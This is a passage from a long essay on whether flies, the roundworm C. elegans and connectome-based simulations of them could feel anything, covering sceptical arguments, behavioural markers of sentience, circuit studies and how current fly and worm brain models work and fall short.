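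Adamo also argues that pain may take too much energy to have evolved in insects. In people, pain involves several large brain regions with many connections running in both directions, and nervous tissue uses a lot of energy. A fly has a tiny brain and lives for a few weeks. If unfelt nociception would protect it almost as well as pain would, natural selection should have favoured the system that uses less energy. This argument is reasonable if feeling requires extra neurons, but nobody knows whether it does. Feeling might instead be what happens when a brain of any size combines information about an animal's needs, memories and surroundings in the right way, in which case it would take no extra energy.

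Other sceptics start from a theory of consciousness. The philosopher Peter Carruthers long defended the view that a state is conscious only if the creature can think about being in it. On this view, a bee can feel pain only if it can think something like "I am in pain", and there is no good evidence that any insect can. Carruthers argued that bees have beliefs and desires, but that they don't consciously experience their perceptions or pains, if we call them that.

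Many people find this hard to accept because it seems to imply that newborn babies don't feel pain either. An animal might also have feelings without being able to reflect on them. Chittka and colleagues recount that in 1902 the psychiatrist Auguste Forel thought that only humans could introspect, but that ants and bees had simpler minds with perceptions and feelings. Carruthers later gave up the higher-order theory. In *Human and Animal Minds* (2019), he adopts global workspace theory instead and claims that there is often no fact of the matter about whether another animal is conscious. If there is no fact of the matter about flies, better experiments couldn't settle whether they are conscious.

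The neuroscientist Brian Key argues that people need a cortex to feel pain, and that its layers, columns and dense connections between regions make this possible. He concludes that fish, which have no such structure, do not feel pain. In a reply to Barron and Klein, he and two colleagues also rejected the case that insects feel. Weir reports in *What It's Like To Be A Worm* that the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls is stricter still, attributing sentience only to animals with mechanisms distinctive of primates, particularly the granular prefrontal cortex, a requirement that would exclude dogs.

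Damage to the human cortex can change or remove particular experiences, which gives Key evidence about how humans feel. It is much weaker evidence that no other structure can produce feeling. Birds lack a six-layered cortex like ours, but they solve difficult problems, and the New York Declaration puts them in the same category as mammals. Key could reply that bird brains contain circuits that work enough like a cortex, which is probably true. But his argument would then depend on how the circuits work rather than how they look, and Barron and Klein could make the same kind of argument for insects.

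Scientists have also been wrong before when they relied on such reasoning. Weir notes that until the 1980s surgeons commonly operated on newborn babies without anaesthesia, partly because they assumed that babies felt no meaningful pain. The comparison with insects is limited, because a baby has a human nervous system and will grow up to tell us about pain, while our last common ancestor with a fly lived more than 500 million years ago.

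### What would change minds

Adamo's objection would be much weaker if researchers found markers that people show only when they are conscious of something. One possible marker is trace conditioning, in which a gap separates a signal from what follows it. In 1998 Robert Clark and Larry Squire found that volunteers learned to blink at a tone that ended shortly before a puff of air only if they had noticed the connection. When the tone and the puff overlapped, volunteers could learn without noticing it. Later researchers have disputed how general this is. *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* reports that fruit flies can learn across such a gap, but they might do it differently from people.

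Birch has suggested a better test. If a picture appears very briefly and another covers it at once, people don't consciously see the first picture, though it can still influence simple responses. Researchers could show bees pictures in the same way. If the bees, like people, then lost several difficult kinds of learning together but kept the easy ones, this would suggest that they also have both conscious and unconscious perception. That result would be much harder to explain away than another example of flexible behaviour.

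That experiment probably wouldn't persuade Key, because bees have no cortex. To change his mind, researchers would need strong evidence that a person can feel pain without a cortex. Carruthers's earlier theory would require signs that insects monitor their own mental states, such as declining a difficult choice when they are likely to get it wrong. There is some evidence that honeybees decline such choices, but they could be doing so because they have learned that hard choices tend to end badly.

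Barron and Klein would have to back down if people with a healthy midbrain but no working cortex feel nothing. Those who believe insects feel pain should also become less confident if injured insects repeatedly ignored drugs known to work on them, or if most of the markers turned up in insects without brains. One marker, learned helplessness, has already been found in headless cockroaches.

### Why the same marker means less in a model

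Suppose someone thinks there is a one in five chance that flies feel, and then learns that flies show a certain marker. The effect on their opinion should depend on how much more likely the marker is if flies feel than if they don't:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(marker if flies feel) ÷ P(marker if they don't).

If the marker is three times as likely in an animal that feels as in one that doesn't, finding it raises the odds that the animal feels from 1:4 to 3:4, and the probability from 20% to 43%.

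A programmer who wants a virtual fly to behave realistically might adjust it until it shows the same marker. The fly would then have the marker whether or not it felt anything, so the two probabilities on the right are equal and the odds don't change. If she gave the fly the alarm formula above, its staying away from food would be no more reason to think it was afraid.

Living flies don't have the same problem, even though natural selection shaped their behaviour. Selection favoured flies that survived, not flies that matched a list of signs of feeling. One way for an animal to survive is to have feelings that make it avoid harm, as ours do. But when a programmer copies the behaviour directly, we already know why it is there, and the explanation doesn't involve feeling.

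A marker that nobody built in would be more informative. For example, a programmer might copy a fly's neurons and connections in detail without looking at how injured flies behave. If removing a virtual leg then made the model jump at 38°C, that would suggest she had captured some of the mechanism that makes real flies do it. The model would need some way for inhibitory neurons to die or stop firing, since that is how the change happens in a living fly. The result still couldn't show that flies feel, or that a program can.

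If a programmer adjusts a model to show a marker of feeling, that marker is no longer evidence that the model feels. Anyone who hopes to learn from a model's behaviour should therefore choose some markers in advance and not use them to build or tune it.

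## Whether a worm with 302 neurons feels anything

A marker is also weak evidence of feeling in a living animal if a very simple mechanism can produce it. The roundworm *C. elegans*, which is about a millimetre long, is a good place to look for such mechanisms. In 1986 it became the first animal with a nearly complete map of its nervous system. It is still among the simplest animals with such a map, and it was the first that people tried to simulate whole.

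*What if worms were sentient?* (Zalucki, Brown and Key, 2023) describes the closest thing the worm has to a brain as a cluster of 180 neurons around its throat. Signals usually pass from sensory neurons through three layers of interneurons to motor neurons, though some connections run backwards or within a layer. About 800 connections occur in every adult, and roughly as many others, mostly weak, vary from worm to worm.

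### What the worm can do

The worm senses chemicals, touch, temperature, light and sound. *Stereotypical Escape Behavior in Caenorhabditis elegans Allows Quantification of Effective Heat Stimulus* (Leung, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2016) describes a model that uses a worm's movements to estimate how strong a heat stimulus it sensed. This is possible because worms escape from heat in a regular way.

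Other behaviour is more flexible. *Developing Valid Behavioural Indicators of Animal Pain* (Irvine, 2020) describes worms that learned to avoid a smell that had been paired with acid. They remembered for up to 24 hours, a long time for an animal that lives two or three weeks. Morphine makes worms less inclined to avoid heat, and the worm's own opioids weaken its response to harm when food is present. After an electric shock, worms speed up and ignore food for a while, and the researchers who found this compared it to fear.

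The worm also makes motivational trade-offs. Experimenters can put a strip of copper solution or concentrated sugar, either of which can harm it, between the worm and a smell that usually means food. The worm is more likely to cross if the smell is stronger, if the barrier is weaker, or if it hasn't eaten for a few hours.

Zalucki and colleagues judge that the worm meets five of the eight criteria that Birch's group proposed, as many as bees do. That could be a reason to think worms more likely to feel something, or to trust the criteria less.

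### The circuit behind one trade-off

Zalucki and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that worms are sentient. They reason that if feelings drive the worm's trade-offs, the neurons that produce a trade-off should also produce the feelings.

One test case is the worm's response to octanol, a smell it avoids. A feeding worm stops soon after it meets the smell, backs up a little, and then moves forward again to keep eating. A hungry worm takes longer to stop, but then backs up further and leaves in a new direction. On the usual interpretation, the hungry worm tolerates the octanol for longer in the hope of finding food.

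To trace the circuit, they combined the results of many earlier experiments. Destroying or silencing a neuron shows whether the behaviour depends on it, and switching the neuron on, often with light, shows whether it can set the behaviour off. They identified five kinds of neuron:

- ASH detects octanol. Worms without it ignore the dilute smell. Switching it on makes worms retreat, but fed and hungry worms retreat in the same way, so other neurons must account for the difference between them.
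- AWC responds to food smells by becoming less active.
- AIB receives signals from both ASH and AWC. Without it, hungry worms stop as quickly as feeding ones.
- RIM makes the response more variable. When experimenters silenced it, the response became more like a reflex.
- AVA starts the backward movement, and worms can't reverse without it.

Each kind has a left and a right neuron, so the circuit has ten cells. Zalucki and colleagues call the circuit necessary and sufficient for the trade-off.

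The word "sufficient" is too strong. They acknowledge that nobody has tested the roles of RIM and AVA with octanol itself. They also report that feeding worms behaved like hungry ones when a pair of throat neurons called NSM could not release serotonin. The trade-off therefore depends on at least one pair of neurons outside the circuit, though the full set may still be very small.

Zalucki and colleagues then compare the worm's circuit with parts of the human nervous system that don't seem to produce feelings by themselves. For example, in the reflex that responds to a stretched muscle, sensory neurons connect to two groups of interneurons in the spinal cord, and some signals skip the first group. The worm's sensory neuron ASH similarly connects to all three layers of interneurons. Yet a spinal cord cut off from the brain doesn't seem to feel anything, while a patient paralysed by a spinal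 injury felt sensations of body position when researchers stimulated the cortex directly. Zalucki and colleagues make similar comparisons with the retina and the first visual area of the cortex. They conclude that the worm's circuit is unlikely to feel anything and that trade-offs are not sufficient evidence of feeling.

The resemblance is rather loose. In the human visual pathway, more connections run backwards than forwards, while in the worm most run forwards. The stretch reflex is also a small part of a much larger system, whereas AIB, RIM and AVA help direct the movement of the whole worm. One of the three researchers, Brian Key, already held that feeling in humans requires the cortex, and someone who doubts that will find the comparison with vision less convincing. Even so, the spinal cord is a good example of how layers of interneurons can produce a flexible response without feeling.

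Zalucki and colleagues also ask what feeling is left to explain once we know which neurons produce a behaviour. This is a weaker objection to worm sentience than it seems. A complete map of a person's neurons might explain why she pulled her hand away from a hot pan, but it wouldn't show that the burn didn't hurt. Her pain might be part of the activity the map helps to explain.

### The dilemma about small circuits

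A handful of neurons may be enough for feeling if a trade-off shows that an animal feels. But if so few neurons aren't enough, then trade-offs can happen without feeling, and they look like poor evidence of feeling in bees and crabs too.

Some people might accept that the worm feels. In *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, Brown and Birch (2025) argue against abandoning a test for sentience merely because worms pass it, since we can't rule out that worms are sentient.

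Someone who accepts this can still think that the worm's feelings might depend on its whole nervous system rather than just those ten cells. A wince is good evidence of pain in a person, although the neurons that move the face don't produce the pain. But we trust winces because people can tell us they are in pain when they wince. Nobody has comparable evidence that a worm's trade-offs go along with feelings elsewhere in its nervous system.

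The alternative is to give less weight to trade-offs. Suppose that 90% of animals that feel make trade-offs and that, because of the worm, we come to believe 80% of animals that don't feel make them too. If we first thought an animal had a 20% chance of feeling, finding that it makes trade-offs would raise that chance only to 22%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a marker can become nearly useless even if no one proves that the worm feels nothing.

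The physiologist Michel Cabanac connected trade-offs with feeling because he thought animals could compare very different things, such as cold and sweetness, on a single scale of pleasure and displeasure. According to Brown and Birch, he and a colleague let thirsty rats go through a tunnel to reach a drink. The rats drank more when the tunnel was warmer and when the drink was sweeter, and the researchers could predict how much the rats would drink with a new combination of the two.

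A worm can compare a smell with a barrier using a much simpler rule, like the one that could explain the bees' choice of feeders. Brown and Birch explain that the worm adds up signals for and against each movement, often in a single neuron, and that hunger changes the strength of some signals. If the worm has a common currency, it may be just that neuron's voltage.

The philosopher Simon Brown doubts that pain is a common currency even in people. He suggests that pain captures our attention and makes it harder to consider anything else, as a bad toothache does when we try to work. If he is right, an animal that calmly weighs an injury against a meal is not behaving much like a person in severe pain.

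### What makes a sign of pain valid

Irvine asks what would make a behaviour good evidence that an animal can feel pain. An experiment has to change the animal's pain, if it has any, and that change has to cause the behaviour. A behaviour that nociception would produce even if the animal felt nothing fails the second condition.

Her example is the rat grimace scale, which rates pain by changes in a rat's eyes, nose, cheeks and whiskers. The scale helps a vet who already believes that rats feel pain judge how much pain a particular rat is in. But rats grimace more or less by reflex, so a grimace is very poor evidence that rats can feel pain at all. A measure can therefore work well in mammals but provide little evidence about pain when researchers apply it to fish or insects.

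She assumes that *C. elegans* does not feel, and uses it to check 14 criteria from earlier research on animal pain. Any criterion the worm meets is not valid as it stands. Sensitivity to the body's own painkillers, physical signs of stress and simple trade-offs all fail this test. In her summary, the only criterion she accepts without qualification is learning to avoid a place where something harmful happened. She thinks several others could be valid if researchers required more complex learning or decisions.

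Irvine admits that her assumption may beg the question, since someone who thinks that worms feel could say that the criteria are working well. But her argument doesn't require certainty about the worm. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that it feels nothing should still become much less confident in a marker of feeling that it shows.

Brown and Birch respond to the dilemma by arguing that some trade-offs are better evidence of feeling than others. A trade-off is better evidence if the animal represents things in the world around it, combines several senses or uses its memory, or if the decision interacts with its attention. Hermit crabs, for example, use sight and touch to judge a shell's size, weight and fit, and it takes higher voltages to make them leave a good shell. Bees choose between hot and cool feeders partly from memory. Brown and Birch conclude that trade-offs in crabs and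 bees have some of these features, while those in worms have none.

This is a good answer to the claim that the worm discredits every trade-off, but it doesn't show that the better trade-offs involve feeling. Brown and Birch acknowledge that it is unclear whether anyone has tested if people need to be conscious to make trade-offs. Until someone tests this, the features on their list are reasonable guesses.

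The neurogeneticist Björn Brembs warns that as researchers explain more behaviour by its neural mechanisms, they risk discarding every behavioural marker of feeling. He points out that a single inhibitory synapse explains one of the worm's trade-offs. In his fruit fly example, dopamine builds up as a male courts and gradually suppresses the neurons that detect threats, so he carries on despite danger. We could say that he has stopped noticing the threat, or that courtship has become worth more to him. Every behaviour has some mechanism, including a person's cry of pain, so a fair test requires deciding in advance which kinds of mechanism would count against feeling.

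### Whether the worm has a map of its surroundings

In *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness*, Barron and Klein say in advance that they are looking for a neural model of the moving animal in its surroundings, like the one they find in insects. Zalucki and colleagues report that Barron and Klein exclude roundworms because a worm responds to what it senses nearby and searches more or less at random. It can't head straight for a place where it found food before.

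Zalucki and colleagues think a later experiment undermines this reason. Worms in a T-shaped maze used touch and their sense of body position to learn which way to go for food. They still went that way after the experimenters removed the food cues. If this shows that worms have a map, Barron and Klein should say that worms feel.

But a worm could pass this test by learning to bend one way at the junction. An experimenter could check for this by turning the maze around, so that the worm had to bend the other way to reach the same place. A worm with a map would go to that place, while a worm that had learned a movement would repeat it and end up on the wrong side. The experimenter would have to remove any smells or textures that marked the correct arm.

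Another test would be whether the worm represents food or only reacts to its smell. Brown and Birch see no sign that it can distinguish food from its smell. Suppose a worm learns that a smell leads to a food, then becomes ill after eating that food without the smell. If it has connected the smell with the food, it should be less eager to follow the smell next time.

*The evolutionary functions of consciousness* explains that Klein and Barron have since developed their theory to emphasise a "phenomenal interface", in which an animal compares the expected value of different actions and updates those values from experience. This returns to the idea of a common currency, but requires more than the worm's addition of signals. The worm also has few movements to compare, mostly going forward, slowing, reversing and turning.

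### What the neuron count leaves out

The worm is more complex than the number 302 can make it seem. A neuron is a living cell with thousands of kinds of molecule, and it can change how it responds without changing its connections. Serotonin and other chemicals also drift between neurons not connected by a synapse. The same wiring can therefore produce different behaviour in a fed worm and a hungry one. Changing a single gene can also alter how a worm behaves. OpenWorm, a project to simulate the whole animal, is still unfinished after more than a decade.

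Someone who thinks worms feel could argue that each neuron is more like a small computer than a switch. A circuit of ten such neurons might then do far more than its wiring diagram shows, and comparing it to a simple reflex would be misleading.

Brown and Birch accept that single neurons can be complex but reply that a simple diagram is enough to explain the trade-offs. Their reply is strong for trade-offs but weaker for the worm as a whole, because the complexity might matter for something else the worm does. But a liver cell also has intricate chemistry, and few people think it feels anything. The processes inside the worm's neurons would make feeling more likely only if they did something relevant, such as keeping a record of the worm's condition that affects all its decisions.

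If features other than wiring contribute to feeling, the case that the worm feels is stronger than its wiring suggests, but the case is weaker for a program that copies only the wiring.

### Whether feeling can be borderline

In a true borderline case, such as Mogensen's half-replaced bronze statue, we could know all the facts and still find no correct answer. People often call the worm a borderline case when they only mean that they aren't sure whether it feels anything. We can be just as unsure whether a coin under a cup is heads up, even though that question has a correct answer.

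Faint feeling is a different case. If a worm has even the slightest discomfort, it definitely feels something, just as a very dim lamp is still on.

Some people think a worm must either feel something or feel nothing, because they find it hard to imagine anything between a slight discomfort and none. But this may only show the limits of imagination. We imagine experiences by having something like them ourselves, so a state that wasn't clearly an experience would be hard to imagine even if it existed.

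A better argument for borderline cases resembles Tomasik's argument about evolution. A worm hatches with 222 neurons and adds the other 80 as it grows, and no single new cell or connection seems important enough to make the difference between feeling and not feeling. However, gradual changes sometimes have sudden effects, as when steadily cooling water freezes. In the worm, the neurons AIB, RIM and AVA tend to switch together between high and low activity, even though their inputs can change gradually. We don't know whether feeling depends on a switch of this kind, so neither side has a decisive argument.

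If feeling is all or nothing, we can reasonably talk about the probability that the worm feels. A low probability wouldn't mean that any feeling it has is mild. A worm might have only one kind of bad experience and have it intensely. If a million normal worms are alike in the relevant way, a 1% chance that worms feel is a 1% chance that all of them do, not a reason to expect that ten thousand of them do.

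If feeling can be borderline, we might learn everything about the worm's nervous system and still have no answer to whether it feels anything. It might also be indeterminate whether hurting a worm wrongs it. We could still choose to give the worm some moral weight, but that would be a moral decision, not an estimate of a hidden fact.

Whether feeling can be borderline also matters for a simulated worm. Suppose living worms feel and a program can feel. If feeling is all or nothing, a small error in the copy might remove it completely or might not affect whether the program feels. If feeling can be borderline, a rough copy could be a borderline case even though the living worm was a clear one. If the living worm is a borderline case, even a functionalist should expect a perfect copy to be one too.

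## What today's worm and fly simulations copy and what they leave out

Nobody has made a precise copy of either animal. In 2011, volunteers started OpenWorm, a project to simulate the whole worm, but it is unfinished.

OpenWorm's virtual body consists of thousands of particles that behave like elastic tissue in a liquid, and it crawls when programmers send waves of contraction along its muscles. A separate program, c302, builds working networks from the wiring diagram, with model neurons ranging from very simple to fairly detailed. But the project has not produced a complete network that makes the body look for food, flee from heat and learn as a living worm does.

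In 2014 Timothy Busbice, one of the project's founders, put a very simple version of the network into a Lego robot. A distance sensor stood in for the worm's sense of touch, and the robot stopped and backed away when it came near a wall. But a robot with two wheels can only go forwards, go backwards or turn, so many different networks would sometimes seem to do the right thing.

### Why the complete wiring was not enough

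A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect to each other, but not how strongly or quickly one affects another. Often it also doesn't show whether a neuron excites or inhibits the ones it connects to.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured these effects directly. They bred worms in which a pulse of light could switch on a single neuron while a microscope recorded the activity of the others. Using 113 worms, they stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes per worm. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of those pairs, or 6%, switching on one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

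They then built a simulation from the wiring diagram and stimulated the same neurons in it. Pairs of neurons that responded strongly in the simulation tended to respond more strongly in living worms too. Overall, though, the match was so poor that R², which equals 1 for perfect agreement, was below zero, meaning that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate.

The mismatch arose partly because the simulation had the wrong strengths and signs for many connections. When the team adjusted these to fit the measurements as well as possible without adding connections, the match improved but was still poor. Chemical signals outside the synapses also contributed to the mismatch. Some neurons affected others within a second without a direct connection, and the wiring predicted neurons' effects on each other slightly better in mutant worms that lack much of this signalling.

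*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* gives a draft map of the worm's neuropeptide signalling. Neuropeptides are small signalling molecules that drift between neurons, and the map shows which neurons could release each one and which could detect it. The resulting network is dense, and researchers have hardly studied several of its most connected neurons. A simulation that uses only the wiring diagram leaves out this signalling.

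Randi and colleagues' measurements don't give modellers a complete list of connection strengths to copy. The worms could not move, and the genetic changes made them less active than normal. Responses between the same two neurons also varied from trial to trial, sometimes switching from excitation to inhibition. Many of the worm's connections may have no single correct strength, because the strength depends on what the worm has been doing.

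Some newer models start with a smaller part of the worm. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a model of a core group of neurons involved in moving forwards and backwards. The researchers stimulated each model neuron in turn and compared the responses with those that Randi and colleagues had measured. Without stimulation, the model settles into a steady state that favours moving forwards, and other research has found a similar bias in the worm. Starting with a small part is a sensible way to make progress, but this model covers only one of the worm's decisions rather than the whole animal.

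### How the fly brain model works

The fly has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm, yet a very simple model of its brain has worked surprisingly well. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) models 127,400 neurons from the map of a female fly's brain. Most wiring-based fly simulations that now run on a home computer use this method or a similar one.

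Each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit that follows two equations:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V<sub>rest</sub>)) ÷ T

dg/dt = −g ÷ τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V<sub>rest</sub> is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is the input still acting on the neuron. The voltage moves towards V<sub>rest</sub> + g at a speed set by T, which is 20 milliseconds, while g fades at a speed set by τ, which is 5 milliseconds. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, drops back to −52 and can't respond for 2.2 milliseconds.

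When a neuron fires, it changes g in every neuron it connects to, after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds. The size of the change is

w = number of synapses × sign × 0.275 millivolts.

The sign is +1 if the neuron excites others and −1 if it inhibits them. The team inferred it from the neuron's chemical transmitter, which a machine-learning program predicted from the microscope images. The only number they tuned was 0.275, which they chose so that strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing neurons would make a motor neuron for the proboscis fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

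All the other numbers come from earlier research on flies and are the same for every neuron. In a living fly, a cell that detects sugar differs in shape and chemistry from one that stores a memory, but in the model they differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons.

The equations also show how much input a neuron needs. The gap between resting and firing is 7 millivolts, and 7 ÷ 0.275 is about 26, so it might seem that 26 excitatory synapses acting at once would be enough. But the input fades before the voltage can catch up with it. If g suddenly jumps by J, then after t milliseconds the voltage has risen by

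(J ÷ 3) × (e<sup>−t/20</sup> − e<sup>−t/5</sup>).

The rise in voltage peaks after about 9 milliseconds at 0.157J, where J is the combined strength of the synapses active at once. Raising the voltage by the 7 millivolts needed to reach the threshold takes a J of about 44.5 millivolts, or about 160 synapses. These could all come from one strongly connected neuron or from many weakly connected ones. Repeated signals can also add up, so a hundred excitatory synapses that are each active about 51 times a second would bring the average voltage to the threshold.

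### What the 91% measures

Shiu and colleagues tested the model mainly on feeding. When they activated its sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. This happened in every run with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 runs when they shuffled the connection strengths at random. So the model's success doesn't come just from having many neurons that excite each other.

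The model also predicted that activating a group of taste neurons labelled Ir94e would make a fly less likely to feed. This surprised people who study taste, because biologists had thought these neurons attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. When the team used light to activate the same neurons in living flies, the flies became less likely to extend the proboscis to a weak sugar solution.

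The team could check 164 of the model's predictions, and 91% of those agreed with experiments. Most of the predictions were about questions such as whether activating a certain type of cell would make the proboscis move, so the 91% doesn't measure how much of what a fly does the model reproduces.

More than half of the predictions came from a single experiment on 106 types of cell. The model predicted that 11 types would move the proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but 4 of them moved it. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Because 92 types had no effect, guessing "no effect" every time would have been right for 87%. The model's accuracy on the remaining predictions was 84%.

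This is a good result for such a simple model, and finding 10 of the 14 cell types that move the proboscis is much harder than guessing "no" each time. But the tests cover short paths from a sense organ to a movement, or to the neurons that trigger one. Someone who thinks a faithful copy of a fly would feel can't conclude much from these tests, because a person's spinal reflexes also follow short paths from the senses to the muscles.

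Neurons in the model brain fire only when something stimulates them, and even strong sugar stimulation activates only 455 of the 127,400. In a living brain many neurons are active all the time, so a cell can have an effect by inhibiting the neurons it connects to. A cell type called Phantom makes living flies extend the proboscis, probably in this way, but it has no effect in the model because the neurons it would inhibit are already silent.

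The model also ignores neuropeptides, direct electrical connections between neurons, differences in neuron shape and the fly's internal state. It treats dopamine and serotonin as ordinary excitatory signals, although in living flies they can change how whole circuits respond. Each experiment consisted of thirty runs of one simulated second. Connection strengths never changed during these runs, so the model could not learn.

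### Eon's fly and the dispute over who does the walking

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this brain model to a body. It announced a "multi-behaviour brain upload" on 7 March and posted the next day that it had uploaded a fruit fly, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант. In the company's video, a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats.

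The body has 87 joints and is modeled on an X-ray scan of a real fly. When it touches virtual sugar, the program activates the taste neurons in the brain model, and virtual dust activates the touch neurons of the antennae. Eon Systems then reads the activity of a small number of output neurons. Two of them steer the fly, another sets its walking speed, and the proboscis motor neuron makes it feed. A living fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. Eon's team set by hand how strongly each chosen neuron affects the body.

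A separate model of the fly's visual system also sends signals to the brain model, but Eon describes these as somewhat "decorative" because they hardly affect what the simulated fly does. Eon also says the simulation largely lacks learning, hormonal changes and internal state. A living fly responds to sugar differently when it is hungry, full, aroused or about to lay eggs. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had not released the code connecting the brain to the body, which was the new part of the work.

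The Carboncopies Foundation, a group that promotes research on brain emulation, objected that the walking and grooming movements are built into the body model. It compared the fly to a puppet whose brain only switches ready-made routines on and off. If the body model already contains the walking movements, a random signal or another animal's brain could also make it look like a walking fly. The foundation added that the glowing brain activity shown beside the fly in the video comes from the visual model, not the one that controls its behaviour.

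Eon also says in its technical description that existing controllers produce the walking, and it compares its output neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals. Eon and Carboncopies disagree mainly about whether the result should be called an upload, and Carboncopies has the better case there. It judges an emulation by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, and the simulated fly reaching its food doesn't show that they do.

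But the brain model contributes more to the fly's behavior than the comparison with a puppet implies. Shiu and colleagues' shuffled networks almost never activated the proboscis, so random wiring would probably not make Eon's fly eat when it touches sugar. Eon could check this by shuffling the connections and rerunning the same scene. If the fly still walked but no longer groomed and fed at the right moments, that would show that the wiring controls the timing of these behaviors and the body model produces the movements.

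Because the body does the walking, lifelike walking is no evidence of a working fly brain. It doesn't follow that the fly feels nothing, since a paralysed person who steers a walking machine still has feelings. Whether the program could feel anything depends on what happens in the brain model, which would be the same if the body were a box on wheels that sent it the same signals.

A later experiment shows that realistic walking can be misleading. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and three colleagues (2026) connected a roundworm's wiring to a simulated fly body. The worm network received signals from the body, and the team trained an artificial neural network to turn the output of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The result walked much like a real fly, even though roundworms have no legs. The team calls the result "biologically meaningless". The journal's reviewers judged the evidence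 solid but wanted more extensive analysis.

In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the fly's connectome as the controller for a simulated fly's body and trained it by trial and error. It learned from fewer attempts than the other networks they tested. This suggests that the wiring of a fly's brain is a good starting point for controlling a fly's body. It doesn't show that the trained network controls the body the way a fly does, because training could have found a different solution.

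### The male fly and the video games

The map that Eon used covers the brain but not the nerve cord, so Eon's model had to leave out the circuits that coordinate the legs. The male fly map of September 2026 covers both. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, count more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synapses in it. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* presents another adult fly map that covers both. Programmers can now trace the mapped connections from the eye to the motor neurons of a leg.

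Within days of the male map's release, people had connected its wiring to Doom, Super Mario 64 and Minecraft. Many of these projects show less than they seem to. Mineault reports that the fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had trained on a single track, couldn't play others, and made little use of what it saw. In some other projects, a flexible program trained on top of the connectome produces most of the behavior, much as in the worm with a fly's body.

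The Doom fly comes closest to a simulated animal that suffers, because its programmer gave it a punishment for taking damage in the game. According to PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*, the program turns each frame of the game into 3,335 brightness signals and 811 colour signals for the model's light-sensing cells. Damage sends a pulse to two dopamine neurons, which changes the strength of almost 4,200 connections to an output neuron in the mushroom body, the part of an insect's brain where it learns to associate smells and sights with rewards and harm.

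The Doom program's punishment pulse has a real counterpart. In living flies, some dopamine neurons signal punishments such as electric shocks, but they work as part of a larger system. *Flies neglect food and endure shocks to seek a dopamine reward*, from Oxford's Centre for Neural Circuits and Behaviour, describes starved flies that ignored food and put up with shocks to reach a smell that researchers had paired with activating reward neurons. Activating those neurons had impaired the neurons that normally signal shock, so an earlier reward changed how the flies responded to a later punishment. In the Doom program, damage triggers the punishment pulse automatically.

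The punishment may not teach the model anything. Its programmer, Alex Wormuth, says there is no evidence that it learns to survive longer, and an earlier version failed his tests of simple conditioning. Qubit also reports that the model still played poorly after several thousand rounds.

Visual information from the game may hardly reach the model's central brain. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), a hobbyist's account of using the same connectome to drive a small walking machine, gives a likely reason. Many cells in the early stages of a fly's vision pass on smoothly varying signals instead of firing spikes. The simulations treat these cells as spiking neurons, so the signal dies out. In the hobbyist's tests, the neurons that carry visual information into the central brain fired at the same very low rate whatever the camera showed. The Doom project adds a constant current near the start of the pathway,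 but according to its notes, the output neurons it monitored stayed silent.

The hobbyist avoided the problem by measuring movement in the camera image with ordinary software and stimulating the simulated fly's motion-detecting neurons directly. The wiring after those neurons worked quite well. An approaching object strongly activated the neuron that triggers a real fly's escape jump, and movement to one side made the left and right steering neurons fire at very different rates.

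The same simulation also has a fault not seen in healthy flies. After almost any stimulus, about 410 cells in and around the centres for smell and memory start firing 400 times a second and never stop. That is close to the limit of about 455 times a second set by the 2.2 milliseconds each model neuron rests after a spike. In a living fly, a smell normally activates only a small share of the memory cells, and neurons that fire very fast tend to slow down. The model's equations don't include this slowing.

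An error like this could make a copy's experience, if it had any, different from a living fly's. The runaway loop might be like a seizure, which in people often involves a loss of consciousness, or it might involve no experience at all.

### Which relevant features the models have

The table compares four models on features that different theories of feeling treat as important. "Not shown" means that the model may have the necessary wiring, but nobody has demonstrated that the wiring produces the feature in the model.

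| Feature, and who thinks it matters | OpenWorm | Shiu and colleagues' brain | Eon's fly | Doom fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons that affect one another as in the living animal (functionalists) | Wiring copied, most strengths uncertain | Partly, for taste and grooming | Same as Shiu and colleagues' brain | Wiring copied, but much of vision fails |
| Information that spreads widely through the brain (global workspace theory) | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
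| A single model of the animal in its surroundings (Barron and Klein) | No | No, it has no body or surroundings | Not shown | Not shown |
| Needs such as hunger that change its decisions (Merker, Seth) | No | No | Largely missing | Not shown |
| Learning to avoid harm (a marker in Birch's criteria) | No | No | Largely missing | Has a learning rule, but no evidence that it works |
| Brain-wide electrical rhythms in the machine itself (Godfrey-Smith) | No | No | No | No |
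| Physical parts that act on one another as neurons do (integrated information theory) | No | No | No | No |
| A living body that maintains itself (biological naturalists) | No | No | No | No |

All four models have "no" in the last three rows because they run on ordinary computers. Better maps of the fly's brain would not change those answers.

Better biology could change some of the others. For example, Shiu and colleagues report that hunger acts mainly on the fly's sugar-sensing neurons and a few of the neurons they connect to. A programmer could make those neurons more sensitive as the virtual fly used up its energy. The fly would then extend its proboscis to weaker sugar when it was hungry, for roughly the same reason a living fly does.

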